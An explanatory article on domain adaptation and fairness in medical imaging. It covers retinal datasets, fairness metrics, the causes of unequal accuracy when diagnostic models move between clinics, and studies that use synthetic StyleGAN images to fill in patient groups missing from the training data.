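# Domain adaptation for fairness in medical imaging: moving diagnostic models between populations without widening demographic gaps

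## What does it mean for a diagnostic model to serve all groups equally in a new clinic?

Domain adaptation is a family of machine-learning methods for adjusting a model to data that differ from its training data. In medical imaging, it is used when a hospital adopts a diagnostic model built elsewhere. The hospital's scanners, patients and mix of diseases may differ from those in the training data, and accuracy often drops. The drop can be larger for one sex, age group or race than for another, for reasons ranging from worse cameras to too few training examples. Fairness researchers in this field study whether adapting the model makes diagnosis more equal as well as more accurate.

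Two Brazilian datasets illustrate what can change when a model moves to a new clinic. *BRSET* contains 16,266 photographs of 8,524 patients, taken with desktop cameras at three outpatient eye centres in São Paulo. About 16% of the patients had diabetes. *mBRSET* covers 1,291 people, all with diabetes, who were photographed with a handheld camera attached to a smartphone during a diabetes campaign in November 2022 in Itabuna, a city in the north-eastern state of Bahia. Wu, Restrepo and colleagues report in *mBRSET* that 92% of them had no health insurance and 56% had not completed primary school. A screening model trained in São Paulo and used in Itabuna would be applied to a different patient population, with a different camera and a higher rate of diabetes.

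A change of camera can matter even within one city. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, fitted classifiers to the São Paulo pictures from Canon cameras and tested them on unseen pictures from Canon and Nikon cameras. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC for detecting diabetic retinopathy was similar on both cameras (0.940 on Canon, 0.946 on Nikon). It fell from 0.976 to 0.909 for age-related macular degeneration and from 0.804 to 0.569 for retinal haemorrhage, though the haemorrhage estimates are imprecise and their 95% intervals overlap. For grading the severity of retinopathy, the effect of changing cameras depended on the classifier. The one that agreed best with the specialists' grades on Canon pictures did much worse on Nikon pictures, while another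 that was slightly worse on Canon did better on Nikon.

The Nikon camera costs less than half as much refurbished. It produced inadequate pictures more than twice as often (18.6% against 8.8%), so Tang could not separate the camera's effect from that of picture quality. Tang also compared results by camera and disease, not by sex or age, so the figures do not show which groups the loss in performance affected.

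### From picture to decision

An image classifier's feature extractor, usually a neural network with many layers, turns the pixels into a list of numbers, called features, which summarise shapes, textures and colours. A smaller component combines the features into a score between 0 and 1. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this component the disease prediction head in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. The clinic picks a threshold and refers everyone whose score reaches it. A lower threshold catches more disease but also sends more healthy people to the specialist.

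Moving a model can disrupt any of these stages. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* reports an extreme case, in which a model that chooses among four diagnoses recognised every retinopathy picture from its own dataset but misclassified all 457 pictures of moderate or worse retinopathy from a French dataset. It gave none of those 457 a retinopathy probability above 0.17. The training pictures had shown mostly advanced disease, and the two datasets had different colour casts. Correcting the colours restored part of the lost performance.

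### The diseases and the images

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina in people with diabetes. Specialists grade it from 0 to 4, where grade 1 means only microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls) and grade 4 includes the growth of new, fragile vessels. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ten datasets, counts grade 1 and above as "any" retinopathy. It counts grade 2 and above, or suspected swelling of the central retina (macular oedema), as "referable", meaning the patient should see a specialist.

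Age-related macular degeneration destroys the macula, the centre of the retina, and with it sharp central vision. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve and is a leading cause of irreversible blindness. A photograph can show only its structural signs at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. These signs are a thinned rim or a large central hollow, which Restrepo and colleagues define as one at least 0.6 times as tall as the disc.

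Most of the pictures are fundus images, which show the back of the eye. A colour fundus camera takes an ordinary photograph, while a scanning laser ophthalmoscope (SLO) sweeps a laser across the retina. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to build a cross-section of the retinal layers, so it can show thinning and swelling directly. A model trained on one type of image does not transfer easily to another. *FairEnc* (2026) trained a glaucoma model on SLO images. It considered colour photographs too different for a direct test, so it fitted a new final classifier before testing on them.

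### Source, target and the two meanings of "domain"

The source is the data a model learned from, and the target is the data from the clinic or population that will use it. Domain adaptation means changing the model or its training data using some knowledge of the target. Adaptation with target labels needs pictures and their diagnoses, and the diagnoses take a lot of specialist work. In Itabuna, two retinal specialists graded the pictures and a third settled disagreements. Adaptation without target labels, such as the colour correction above, needs only the pictures, which a clinic collects anyway.

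In source-only training, which the literature calls domain generalization, the developer uses nothing from the target and tries to make the model robust in advance. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, also distinguish it from domain adaptation by whether the developer has examples from the target.

Some authors use "domain" to mean a hospital or a camera, others use it to mean a demographic group, and Creager and colleagues use "domains", "environments" and "groups" interchangeably. They recount that early work on fair machine learning borrowed its tools from domain adaptation, which helps explain the mixed usage. One of these tools, domain-adversarial training, shapes the features so that a second network cannot identify which site an image came from. *FAST-CAD* (2025), a paper on stroke diagnosis, describes how researchers applied this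 idea to fairness by replacing sites with demographic attributes.

Domain adaptation and fairness may use the same mathematics, but their aims are different. A developer who treats men and women as domains wants the model to behave alike for both. If the domains are hospitals, the developer wants accuracy at the new hospital. That objective doesn't address how errors are distributed among patients there, so an average gain may go entirely to the largest group. Some algorithms can serve either aim. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) discusses one, GroupDRO, which trains a model to minimize the highest loss in any group. The labels the developer supplies determine whether those groups are hospitals or races.

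*RED-Sphere* (2026), a hybrid, describes training on one population and testing on others, so its targets are demographic groups, but its stated objective is not to equalize groups during training. Higher accuracy in a target population narrows a gap only if the model served that population worse to begin with.

Cameras and populations often change together, which makes it hard to tell how much each affects the results. Restrepo and colleagues tested general-purpose vision networks on both Brazilian datasets, fitting a final classifier for each. Mean AUC was 0.822 on the São Paulo pictures and 0.754 on the handheld ones from Itabuna. They warn against attributing the difference to the camera alone, because the patients and the mix of diagnoses also differ. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* concludes that success on an unfamiliar camera is not evidence of success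 in an unfamiliar population, or the other way round.

### Measuring equality

In a hypothetical clinic, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 have referable retinopathy. The model finds 90 of the 100 in group A and 80 of the 100 in group B, and it correctly clears 810 of the 900 healthy people in each group. Sensitivity, the share of sick people the model finds, is 90% in group A and 80% in group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. Specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, is 90% in both groups.

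The common fairness measures differ in which quantity must be equal across groups. Here, Y = 1 means that a person has the disease, Ŷ = 1 means that the model predicts disease, S is the model's score and G is the person's group.

| Measure | What must be the same in every group | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity, P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1, G) | 90% and 80%: fails |
| Equalized odds | Sensitivity and specificity | Fails on sensitivity alone |
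| Demographic parity | Share of positive predictions, P(Ŷ = 1 given G) | 18% and 17%: nearly holds |
| Calibration by group | Agreement of score and risk, P(Y = 1 given S = s, G) = s | The counts alone cannot settle it |

Calibration by group means that among patients with a score of 0.2, one in five has the disease, whichever group they belong to. Demographic parity, which requires equal referral rates, suits diagnosis badly because prevalence (the share of a group that has the disease) often differs. If 100 of 1,000 people in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B were sick, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups would rightly refer 18% of group A and 26% of group B. When prevalence differs, an imperfect model cannot in general satisfy both calibration by group and equalized odds, which requires equal sensitivity and specificity across groups.

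AUC does not depend on a decision threshold, so groups with equal AUCs can still have different error rates once a threshold is set. Some studies combine the overall AUC and each group's distance from it into one measure, the equity-scaled AUC. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, give an example of unequal errors from a Boston hospital. Their ordinary model for the label "No Finding" had no significant difference in AUC between Black and White patients, but at one fixed threshold it wrongly labeled sick Black patients as healthy more often than it did sick White patients. A positive prediction for this label means that the patient is healthy, so the dangerous error is a false positive. Yang and colleagues therefore compare false-positive rates for "No Finding" and false-negative rates for every disease, and treat equality in the relevant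 rate as equal opportunity.

Measured gaps can be unreliable when groups are small. With only 100 sick people in each group, the 10-point gap above has a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 20 points. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) add in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* that the usual measure of calibration error gets worse as the sample shrinks, so a model can look badly calibrated for a minority group merely because the group is small.

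Sensitivity also leaves out people whose images are too poor to grade. *From validation to public health impact* cites a synthesis of 34 real-world studies of retinopathy screening with a pooled sensitivity of 94%, but that figure covers only gradable images. If one group is more often photographed with a worse camera and so has more ungradable images, sensitivity does not reflect part of that group's disadvantage.

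Often no one can calculate the gap between demographic groups. Nakayama, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Ophthalmology and Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed public fundus datasets totaling 131,459 images and found that none recorded ethnicity.

### Three ways to close a gap

Suppose the clinic wants the gap in the example gone, and the model's developer offers three revised versions.

| Version | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B | Gap | Sick people missed |
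|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 30 |
| Raise the lower | 90% | 90% | 0 | 20 |
| Lower the higher | 80% | 80% | 0 | 40 |
| Lower both | 70% | 70% | 0 | 60 |

All three satisfy equal opportunity perfectly. The first finds ten more sick people in group B. The second finds nobody new and misses ten more in group A. The third is worse for everyone. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for closing a gap by making the better-served group, or every group, worse off.

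The easiest way to catch more cases in group B, the lower-performing group, is to lower its threshold. That might catch the ten extra cases, but it might also refer 45 more healthy people, which would cut specificity in group B from 90% to 85% and break equalized odds. The clinic would also need to know each patient's group, and *OxEnsemble* (2025) notes that the image does not come with that label. Domain adaptation is attractive because, if it works, it could produce better features that catch the ten cases without the extra referrals.

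Levelling down is a practical risk. A rule of equal sensitivity doesn't specify what the shared sensitivity should be, and developers usually choose the level that keeps overall accuracy as high as possible. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that accuracy suffers least when the method changes the predictions the model was least sure of, so it turns some doubtful negatives positive in the worse-served group and some doubtful positives negative in the better-served one. In the example, both groups might end up with 85% sensitivity. The model would still miss 30 sick people, but group A would have five more of them and group B five fewer.

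Zhang and colleagues tested three methods that penalise a chest X-ray model during training for scoring the groups differently. A heavy enough penalty eliminated the gaps in sensitivity and specificity but substantially lowered AUC. The only gains for any group were in sensitivity, and they came with lower specificity.

A useless model can have no gap between groups. Ferrante and Echeveste give the example of a coin toss, which would miss half the sick people in each group. A model that calls everyone healthy also satisfies equal opportunity, though it misses every sick person. Restrepo and colleagues found something similar in their retinal benchmark. General image-and-text models not fitted to retinal data had a mean AUC of 0.549, hardly better than guessing, but their fairness score was 0.934 (higher is better). General vision networks had a mean AUC of 0.828 and a lower fairness score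 of 0.899. Across the benchmark, models with higher AUC tended to have larger gaps in equal opportunity and equalized odds.

So a gap means little without each group's own performance, and Ferrante and Echeveste ask authors to report both, along with the average. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) applies a related test, which requires that no group have a higher error under the fairer model than under the baseline. If performance is measured by sensitivity, only the version that raises group B's sensitivity passes. For a model moving to a new clinic, the sensible baseline is the unadapted model on that clinic's own patients, since the model may be unable to match its source results for any group.

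## Why does a model lose more accuracy for some groups than for others?

When a model moves to a new clinic, the images may look different, more of the patients may be sick, or the specialists may use different rules to record diagnoses. Any of these changes can reduce accuracy more for one group than for another. Researchers describe them as shifts in probability distributions. Below, X is the image, Y is the recorded diagnosis, and A is the patient's demographic group (G in the earlier table of fairness measures). Z is the patient's true condition, which may differ from the recorded diagnosis.

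| What changes | Symbol | Retinal example | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The images | P(X) | A handheld camera replaces a desktop one | Correcting colours or matching features, using unlabelled images from the clinic |
| Prevalence | P(Y) | A model trained on general eye patients screens only people with diabetes | Adjusting scores or thresholds to the new prevalence |
| Prevalence within a group | P(Y given A) | Macular degeneration is more common among older patients at the new clinic than at the old one | The same adjustment, made group by group |
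| Appearance within a group | P(X given A) | One group has a darker retinal background, or arrives with more advanced retinopathy | Labelled images from that group; unlabelled ones may not be enough |
| Labelling practice | P(Y given Z) | Graders at one hospital see the patient's medical history, while graders at another see only the picture | New labels, made under a single rule |

### Images, prevalence and labels

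Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, isolated the effect of image quality on each group by changing the images but not the patients. They added noise like that of a low-dose scan to chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford, then cleaned up the images with AI reconstruction models and ran an unchanged diagnostic model on them. Mean AUC across 12 findings changed by only about 1%. But the equalized odds gap between the sexes grew significantly in eight of the 36 combinations of finding and reconstruction method, and it did not shrink significantly in any. For age, 12 gaps changed significantly, and eight of those narrowed. Most of the changes were modest, though some were about five points of sensitivity or specificity.

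Prevalence is easier to compare between sites. Yang and colleagues use the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no diagnosis is the difference between the two rates. The label "No Finding" applies to 10.0% of the images in CheXpert and 39.8% of those in MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, a distance of 29.8 percentage points. To compare the images themselves, they run the images through a pretrained network and measure the distance between the resulting features. Their chest X-ray collections differed significantly in both images (P(X)) and prevalence (P(Y)). Within most demographic groups, the collections also differed significantly in prevalence (P(Y given A)) and images (P(X given A)).

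A difference in prevalence between groups can produce unequal errors even when the disease looks the same in everyone. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient is sick are the odds in the patient's group multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such a picture is among sick people than among healthy ones:

odds(sick, given image and group) = odds(sick, given group) × P(image given sick) / P(image given healthy)

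Suppose 20% of older patients and 10% of younger ones in the training data have macular degeneration, and an image has a likelihood ratio of 4 for the disease. The odds are 1/4 × 4 = 1 for an older patient, a risk of 50%, and 1/9 × 4 = 4/9 for a younger one, a risk of 31%. A model that can tell age from the image will learn to give these two scores. At a referral threshold of 40%, it refers the older patient but not the younger one, though their retinas show the same signs. The model is well calibrated in both groups but misses a larger share of the sick younger patients than of the sick older ones. It would still do so at a new clinic where the disease was equally common in both groups.

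Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that when groups differ in make-up and prevalence, a single threshold will probably give unequal results, even if the relation between image features and disease holds in every group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which covers 702,206 images from ten public datasets, also traces the differences to the shared threshold. A developer can fix this kind of error without retraining the feature extractor. Prevalence explains only part of the problem, because when Yang and colleagues equalized it across age and race in a chest X-ray test set, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained.

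Before correcting for prevalence, a developer has to decide what the recorded rates mean. If a dataset contains few cases of retinopathy in one group, that group may have less retinopathy, or it may have had fewer eye examinations. Only the first explanation supports a lower risk score for the group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that opposing causal accounts can always fit the same data, so every method of measuring or reducing bias depends on assumptions about causes.

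Differences in appearance are harder to handle. P(X given A) changes whenever prevalence does, because more disease means more images with lesions. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) therefore compares images from people with the same diagnosis. If one group usually sees a doctor later, its disease is typically more advanced, and a model trained on that group may learn to look for larger lesions than are typical in another group. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) suggests that such hidden differences may explain why some bias mitigation methods have failed in experiments. Matching the two groups' features can make the problem worse. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, warn that forcing features to be the same everywhere may suppress variation that matters for diagnosis.

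No adaptation method that uses only images can correct a difference in labelling. If doctors have missed disease more often in one group, the model learns to miss it too, and those misses will be scored as correct if the same doctors labelled the test set. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that such a model cannot be expected to perform well across groups, because the link between image and label differs between them. Retinal datasets often give too little information to check for this. *Assessment of Clinical Metadata on the Accuracy of Retinal Fundus Image Labels*, a study from Uganda, examined the labelling protocols of four widely used collections, including the São Paulo dataset *BRSET*. None of the protocols mentioned whether the graders had seen clinical information about the patient.

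### Pigment in the retina

Melanin, the pigment in skin and hair, also colours the retina and the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina. More melanin makes the background of a fundus image, a photograph of the back of the eye, darker. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* (Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure this pigmentation. The software discards poor-quality images, masks out the blood vessels and the optic disc, and averages the colour of the remaining background, ignoring brightness. It then reduces that colour to one number, the retinal pigment score, which is higher for more pigmented retinas.

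They scored 74,851 photographs of 44,320 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Of these people, 92% described themselves as white. After adjusting for age, sex, skin colour, hair colour and several other factors, the score was 1.15 standard deviations higher among Black participants than among white ones, and 1.49 higher among Chinese participants. But the groups overlapped widely. When the researchers divided the range of scores into fifths, every ethnic group had pictures in every fifth, except that the palest had none from Chinese participants. The score alone therefore cannot identify a person's ethnicity. Of the 20 genetic regions associated with the score, 17 already had known links to hair, skin or eye colour, which supports the idea that it measures pigment.

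The median score was −0.8 in UK Biobank, 27.9 in a set of pictures of Aboriginal Australians, 29.8 in a Chinese dataset and 40.2 in a Tanzanian one. These pictures came from different cameras, and the score is not yet standardized across camera types, so equipment may explain part of the difference.

There is little direct evidence that pigment affects diagnostic accuracy. Rajesh and colleagues cite a model for macular degeneration that gave more false positives in people with a certain variant near the gene *HERC2*, a region associated with their pigment score. They also cite a suggestion that drusen, the deposits typical of the disease, may stand out more against a dark background. If so, a darker fundus could make some diseases easier to detect. Pigment also varies so much within each ethnic group that a method that treats all images from one group as alike will misdescribe many of its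 members. The researchers propose reporting a model's accuracy across the range of pigment scores, much as dermatologists do with skin-tone scales.

### Recovering race from an image

A neural network given the whole image can come close to identifying a person's race, although the pigment score cannot identify ethnicity. *Association of Biomarker-Based Artificial Intelligence with Risk of Racial Bias* (Coyner, Singh and colleagues, 2023) used 4,095 fundus images of 245 newborns being screened for retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retinal blood vessels in babies born early. Parents reported 94 of the infants as Black and 151 as White. Networks trained on the colour images to distinguish the two groups reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.999, where 1 is perfect.

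The researchers then tried to remove the racial information. A second network converted each picture into a greyscale map of the major arteries and veins, with no background colour. Race was almost as easy to recover from these maps, with an area under the curve of 0.938 for single images and 0.995 when the researchers combined each infant's images. The networks could still learn to distinguish the groups after the researchers removed differences in vessel brightness and made every vessel the same width. Correcting an image's colours is therefore unlikely to hide a patient's race from a model. The experiment didn't establish which feature of the maps the networks used to identify race. The vessels may differ between the groups, or the conversion may have traced them differently against darker and lighter backgrounds.

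*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models can also identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, chest CT scans and mammograms. However, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other hospitals, but that their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. It attributes the race predictions to characteristics that happened to be more common in one racial group of the study population.

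These experiments show that a model could use race in its diagnoses, as the model in the macular degeneration example used age. They do not show that a given diagnostic model does so, or that its errors are unequal as a result.

### Who is missing from the data

A model may also do badly for a group because its training data included few examples from that group. *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found 94 open datasets with 507,724 images. Only one dataset came from sub-Saharan Africa and two from South America, compared with 34 from Europe. None came from 172 countries that have 45% of the world's population. Three datasets supplied more than half of all the images, so many research groups are likely to train on the same patients.

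Krzywicki, Brona and colleagues (2023) updated the count for colour fundus photographs in *A Global Review of Publicly Available Datasets Containing Fundus Images*. They listed 127 datasets and could establish a region of origin for 73, none of which came from Africa. They classified each dataset by the location of whoever shared it, so datasets from elsewhere may include a few African patients.

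Most of these datasets also lack the information needed to calculate an accuracy gap between groups. In Khan and colleagues' review, 74% reported nothing about patients' age, sex or ethnicity, even in summary. Commercial products are somewhat better documented. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) identified 36 AI products for analysing eye images that were approved in Europe, Australia or the United States. Seven had no published evaluation. Evaluations of the others used 192 datasets or groups of patients, of which 52% reported age, 51% sex and 21% ethnicity.

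Some newer datasets include more information about patients. The *Datasheet for the IDHea Primary Care Screening Dataset* describes 427,182 fundus photographs of 161,705 people at 643 sites in the United States, with each patient's age, sex and partial postcode, plus retinal pigment scores. Harvard-FairVision, a set of scanning laser images, includes race and ethnicity as well as age and sex. Recorded race can still mislead when a study combines hospitals. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR come from two hospitals with different racial mixes, so a difference between the hospitals could be mistaken for a difference between races. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* therefore tests for racial differences within each hospital.

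### Dividing the gap into its parts

When a gap appears at a new hospital, the model may have brought it from the source, or the move may have created it. Yang and colleagues separate the two with a simple decomposition. For any error rate and any two groups,

gap in target = gap in source + (rise in group 1's error rate − rise in group 2's error rate)

where each gap is group 1's error rate minus group 2's. If the move raises both error rates by the same amount, the gap stays as it was. It widens when the group that was already worse off loses more.

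The article's worked example is a model trained on CheXpert, from Stanford, to predict "No Finding" and then tested on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston. A false positive here is a sick patient whom the model calls healthy. At Stanford, the false-positive rates of women and men differed by 0.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 points higher than at Stanford for women and 0.8 points higher for men, so the gap grew to 0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2 points. (The article gives the Stanford gap as −0.1, but the sum comes to 3.2 only if the rate there was higher for women.) Because nearly the whole gap arose in the move, a fairness check at Stanford would have found almost no difference between women and men.

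By the same arithmetic, adaptation can help both groups without changing the gap between them. A method that lowered both rates in Boston by 0.8 points would return men to their source rate, but women's false-positive rate would still be 3.2 points higher than men's. To narrow the gap, the method has to lower women's rate by more than men's. The decomposition can't be used to work out how, because it doesn't explain why women's rate rose more.

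### Finding the cause of a failure

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) use statistical tests to look for such causes. They first draw a causal graph of the task. For skin disease, they assume that age and sex influence both the disease and the image, and that the disease influences the image. They then test whether the change of site directly affects each variable. To compare disease rates, for example, they weight the cases so that both sites have the same mix of ages and sexes. If the rates still differ, age and sex cannot fully explain the difference.

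The graph also implies that the gap in equalized odds stays the same when a model moves to a new site if, among patients of the same group with the same diagnosis, the images have the same distribution at both sites. This condition holds when only prevalence changes, but generally not when the new site uses a different camera.

A dermatology model was trained on 12,024 cases from two American states to recognize 26 skin conditions, plus a category for all others. The researchers counted a prediction as accurate if the correct condition was among the model's three best guesses. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on new American cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. Tests showed that everything in the researchers' graph except the sex ratio had shifted between the two populations. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age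 of 44 compared with 40. Three conditions differed in prevalence even after the researchers accounted for age and sex, and the images differed among patients with the same condition, age and sex. For example, among older women with one type of growth, the typical case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States. Correcting only the age mix or only the prevalence would have left part of the problem.

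The second case used hospital records instead of images. The researchers had data on 17,641 patients in general intensive care units and trained a model on 80% of them to predict who would stay longer than three days. They tested it on another 10% of those patients and on 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 point in the general units to 2.7 points in the cardiac units. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but the model was less accurate for people aged 45 to 64 than for other age groups in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units. The most likely cause was the reason for admission, which affects nearly everything in a patient's record but was not given to the model.

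Schrouff and colleagues then tried to remove the age gap by adjusting the model's predictions in the general units to satisfy equalized odds. The accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units but rose to 11.4 in the cardiac units, because the correction had been fitted to a pattern of errors that did not exist there.

The tests are limited partly because the researchers chose the causal graphs themselves and call them illustrative. With few cases, the tests can miss a real shift, so finding no change at the new site is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The method also needs diagnoses and demographic data from the new site. For retinal disease, that rules out most of the public datasets in Khan and colleagues' review.

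## Can synthetic images stand in for patients missing from the training data?

A developer whose training set lacks sick patients from one group would ideally photograph more of them, but researchers have also tried generating the missing images. A generative model learns patterns from existing images and produces new ones with similar patterns, which the developer can add to the training set under a label such as "referable retinopathy". This can raise sensitivity in that group, but in the two retinal studies that introduced this approach, the retrained models still missed close to half of the group's real cases.

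Both studies came from Johns Hopkins University. *Addressing AI Bias in Retinal Disease Diagnostics* (Burlina, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) dealt with diabetic retinopathy. *AI Fairness via Domain Adaption Application to AMD Detection* (Joshi and Burlina, 2020) applied the same idea to age-related macular degeneration. It describes the approach as a form of domain adaptation in which the target is the missing group of patients instead of a new clinic.

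### Editing a generated retina

Both studies used StyleGAN, which consists of two competing networks. One produces images, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. StyleGAN builds each image from a list of numbers called a latent vector, and a small change to the vector makes a small change to the picture. But the researchers had to train it on the same incomplete data as the diagnostic model, so it had never seen a diseased retina from a darker-skinned patient. They therefore generated retinas of a kind it had seen and edited them. For retinopathy, the steps were:

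1. Train StyleGAN on the incomplete data and generate about 120,000 images, keeping the latent vector of each.
2. Train a classifier on real images to tell darker-skinned people's retinas from lighter-skinned people's, and use it to label generated images.
3. Train a second classifier to predict those labels from the latent vectors alone.
4. Choose 10,660 generated images that the original diagnostic model calls referable retinopathy, and change their latent vectors in small steps until the second classifier judges each retina to be a darker-skinned person's.
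5. Turn the new vectors into images, add them to the training set as diseased retinas of darker-skinned people, and train a new diagnostic model.

The fourth step uses gradient descent. If w is the latent vector and y(w) is the second classifier's probability that the retina belongs to a darker-skinned person, each step is

w(new) = w − η ∇(y(w) − 1)²

The squared term measures the distance from the desired probability of 1. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which that distance grows fastest, so the edit moves the opposite way, and η controls how far. Because each step recalculates the direction, the path can curve. Burlina and colleagues warn that a straight path would also change the blood vessels and the lesions.

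The second classifier was trained only on generated images that looked healthy. Every darker-skinned patient in the training data was healthy, so a classifier trained on all the images might have learned that dark retinas have no lesions. Editing a diseased retina to look darker could then have removed the lesions from the image.

The edit can also go the other way, starting with a darker-skinned person's healthy retina and adding disease. Burlina and colleagues tried both directions, while Joshi and Burlina used only the second. In both cases, the lesions come from lighter-skinned patients (white patients in the macular study), because no one else in the training data had the disease.

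### Retinopathy: equal accuracy, unequal sensitivity

Burlina and colleagues built a deliberately biased dataset from EyePACS, a public collection of 88,692 fundus photographs of 44,346 people. Their training and validation data had 10,660 diseased and 5,330 healthy retinas from lighter-skinned people, but only healthy retinas, 5,330 of them, from darker-skinned people. They tested each model on 400 real images, 100 for each combination of skin tone and disease status.

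| Model | Accuracy, lighter / darker | Sensitivity, lighter / darker | Specificity, lighter / darker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic images | 73.0% / 60.5% | 85% / 35% | 61% / 86% |
| Diseased retinas made darker | 78.5% / 71.0% | 74% / 56% | 83% / 86% |
| Dark retinas given disease | 72.0% / 71.5% | 78% / 58% | 66% / 85% |

Adding disease to images of dark retinas cut the accuracy gap, the paper's measure of fairness, from 12.5 percentage points to 0.5. But the model still detected disease in 78% of the lighter-skinned patients who had it and only 58% of the darker-skinned patients who had it. Accuracy was nearly equal because more false alarms in the lighter-skinned group offset the missed disease in the darker-skinned group. Darkening images of diseased retinas left an accuracy gap of 7.5 points but came closer to equalized odds, which requires equal sensitivity and specificity across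 groups. The gaps were 18 points in sensitivity and 3 in specificity, compared with 20 and 19 for the first method.

Both edits also caused some levelling down, with sensitivity for lighter-skinned patients falling by 11 points with one edit and 7 with the other. The gains for darker-skinned patients were larger, so the total number of sick people missed in the test set fell from 80 to 70 with one edit and 64 with the other.

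The estimates are imprecise because there are so few test images. The 0.5-point gap has a 95% interval from −8.3 to 9.3. The original gap of 12.5 points was statistically significant and the later ones were not, but the paper does not test whether the gap itself shrank significantly. A further 6,291 images of darker-skinned people with referable retinopathy provide better evidence of a gain. Sensitivity on these images rose from 38.5% to 52.6% with the first edit and to 49.8% with the second, with margins of error of about 1.2 points. The synthetic images therefore helped the missing group, although the retrained models still missed about half the cases.

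### Macular degeneration: gains for both groups

Joshi and Burlina used photographs from AREDS, an American study of eye disease whose participants reported their own race. They again removed every diseased image of one group, this time African Americans, from the training data, and tested on 308 images. Adding synthetic images raised accuracy from 80.5% to 85.7% for white participants and from 63.0% to 79.9% for African Americans, narrowing the gap from 17.5 points to 5.8. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about six to eight points.

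Part of the gain may be unrelated to race. The paper's text describes the training data as having equal numbers of healthy and diseased images, but its table lists 5,529 healthy and 1,843 diseased. If the table is right, the imbalance would have biased the original model towards predicting "healthy" for patients of every race, and adding diseased images would also have corrected that bias.

The researchers also had 614 more images of African Americans with the disease. The original model recognized the disease in 42.5% of them and the new one in 54.2%, well below the new model's accuracy of 79.9% on the test set. Accuracy also counts healthy eyes, so a model can score well while missing much of the disease. But that doesn't fully explain the difference. Half of the African American test images were healthy, so even if the model made no mistakes on those, it must have found at least 59.7%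 of the diseased ones to reach 79.9%. The small test set probably made the model look better than it was. The paper doesn't report sensitivity for each group, so we can't tell from its results whether the model came close to equal opportunity.

### What the deleted group leaves uncertain

Few real datasets have a group with thousands of healthy patients and no sick ones. By creating one, the researchers gave the model an unusually strong shortcut. In the retinopathy data, two thirds of the images from lighter-skinned people showed disease, while none from darker-skinned people did. A model that could recognize pigment would have learned to label dark retinas healthy, much as the model in the earlier age example gave younger patients lower scores. The original model's results fit this explanation, since it detected only 35% of the disease in darker-skinned people but correctly labeled 86%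 of their healthy retinas.

Synthetic images may therefore have helped both by giving the model examples of lesions on a dark background and by breaking the link between a dark background and health. Neither study separated these effects. Training another model without the healthy dark retinas could have done so, because it would have broken the link without adding synthetic lesions.

A follow-up offers some indirect evidence. Paul, Hadzic and colleagues (2020), in *TARA*, compared synthetic images with adversarial training, which penalizes a model for features that reveal the patient's group. They replaced the clinician's judgement of skin tone with an index called the individual typology angle, which software computes from the colour of the retina:

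ITA = (180/π) × arctan((L − 50) / b)

L is lightness and b is the position between blue and yellow. The researchers counted retinas scoring 19 or below as dark and removed images of diseased dark retinas from the training data.

On 2,400 test images, synthetic images raised accuracy from 70.0% to 71.5%, while adversarial training raised it to 76.1% without adding any images. Combining the two gave 78.0%. This suggests that breaking the link between pigment and diagnosis mattered more than supplying lesions. The original gap in accuracy between dark and light retinas was only 3.5 points, with a margin of error of 3.7, so even removing all the diseased dark retinas from the training data did not produce a clear gap by this measure. On the earlier study's 400 test images, synthetic images reduced the gap from 10.5 points to 7.5, and the best combination reduced it to 0.5, with margins of error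 of eight to nine points.

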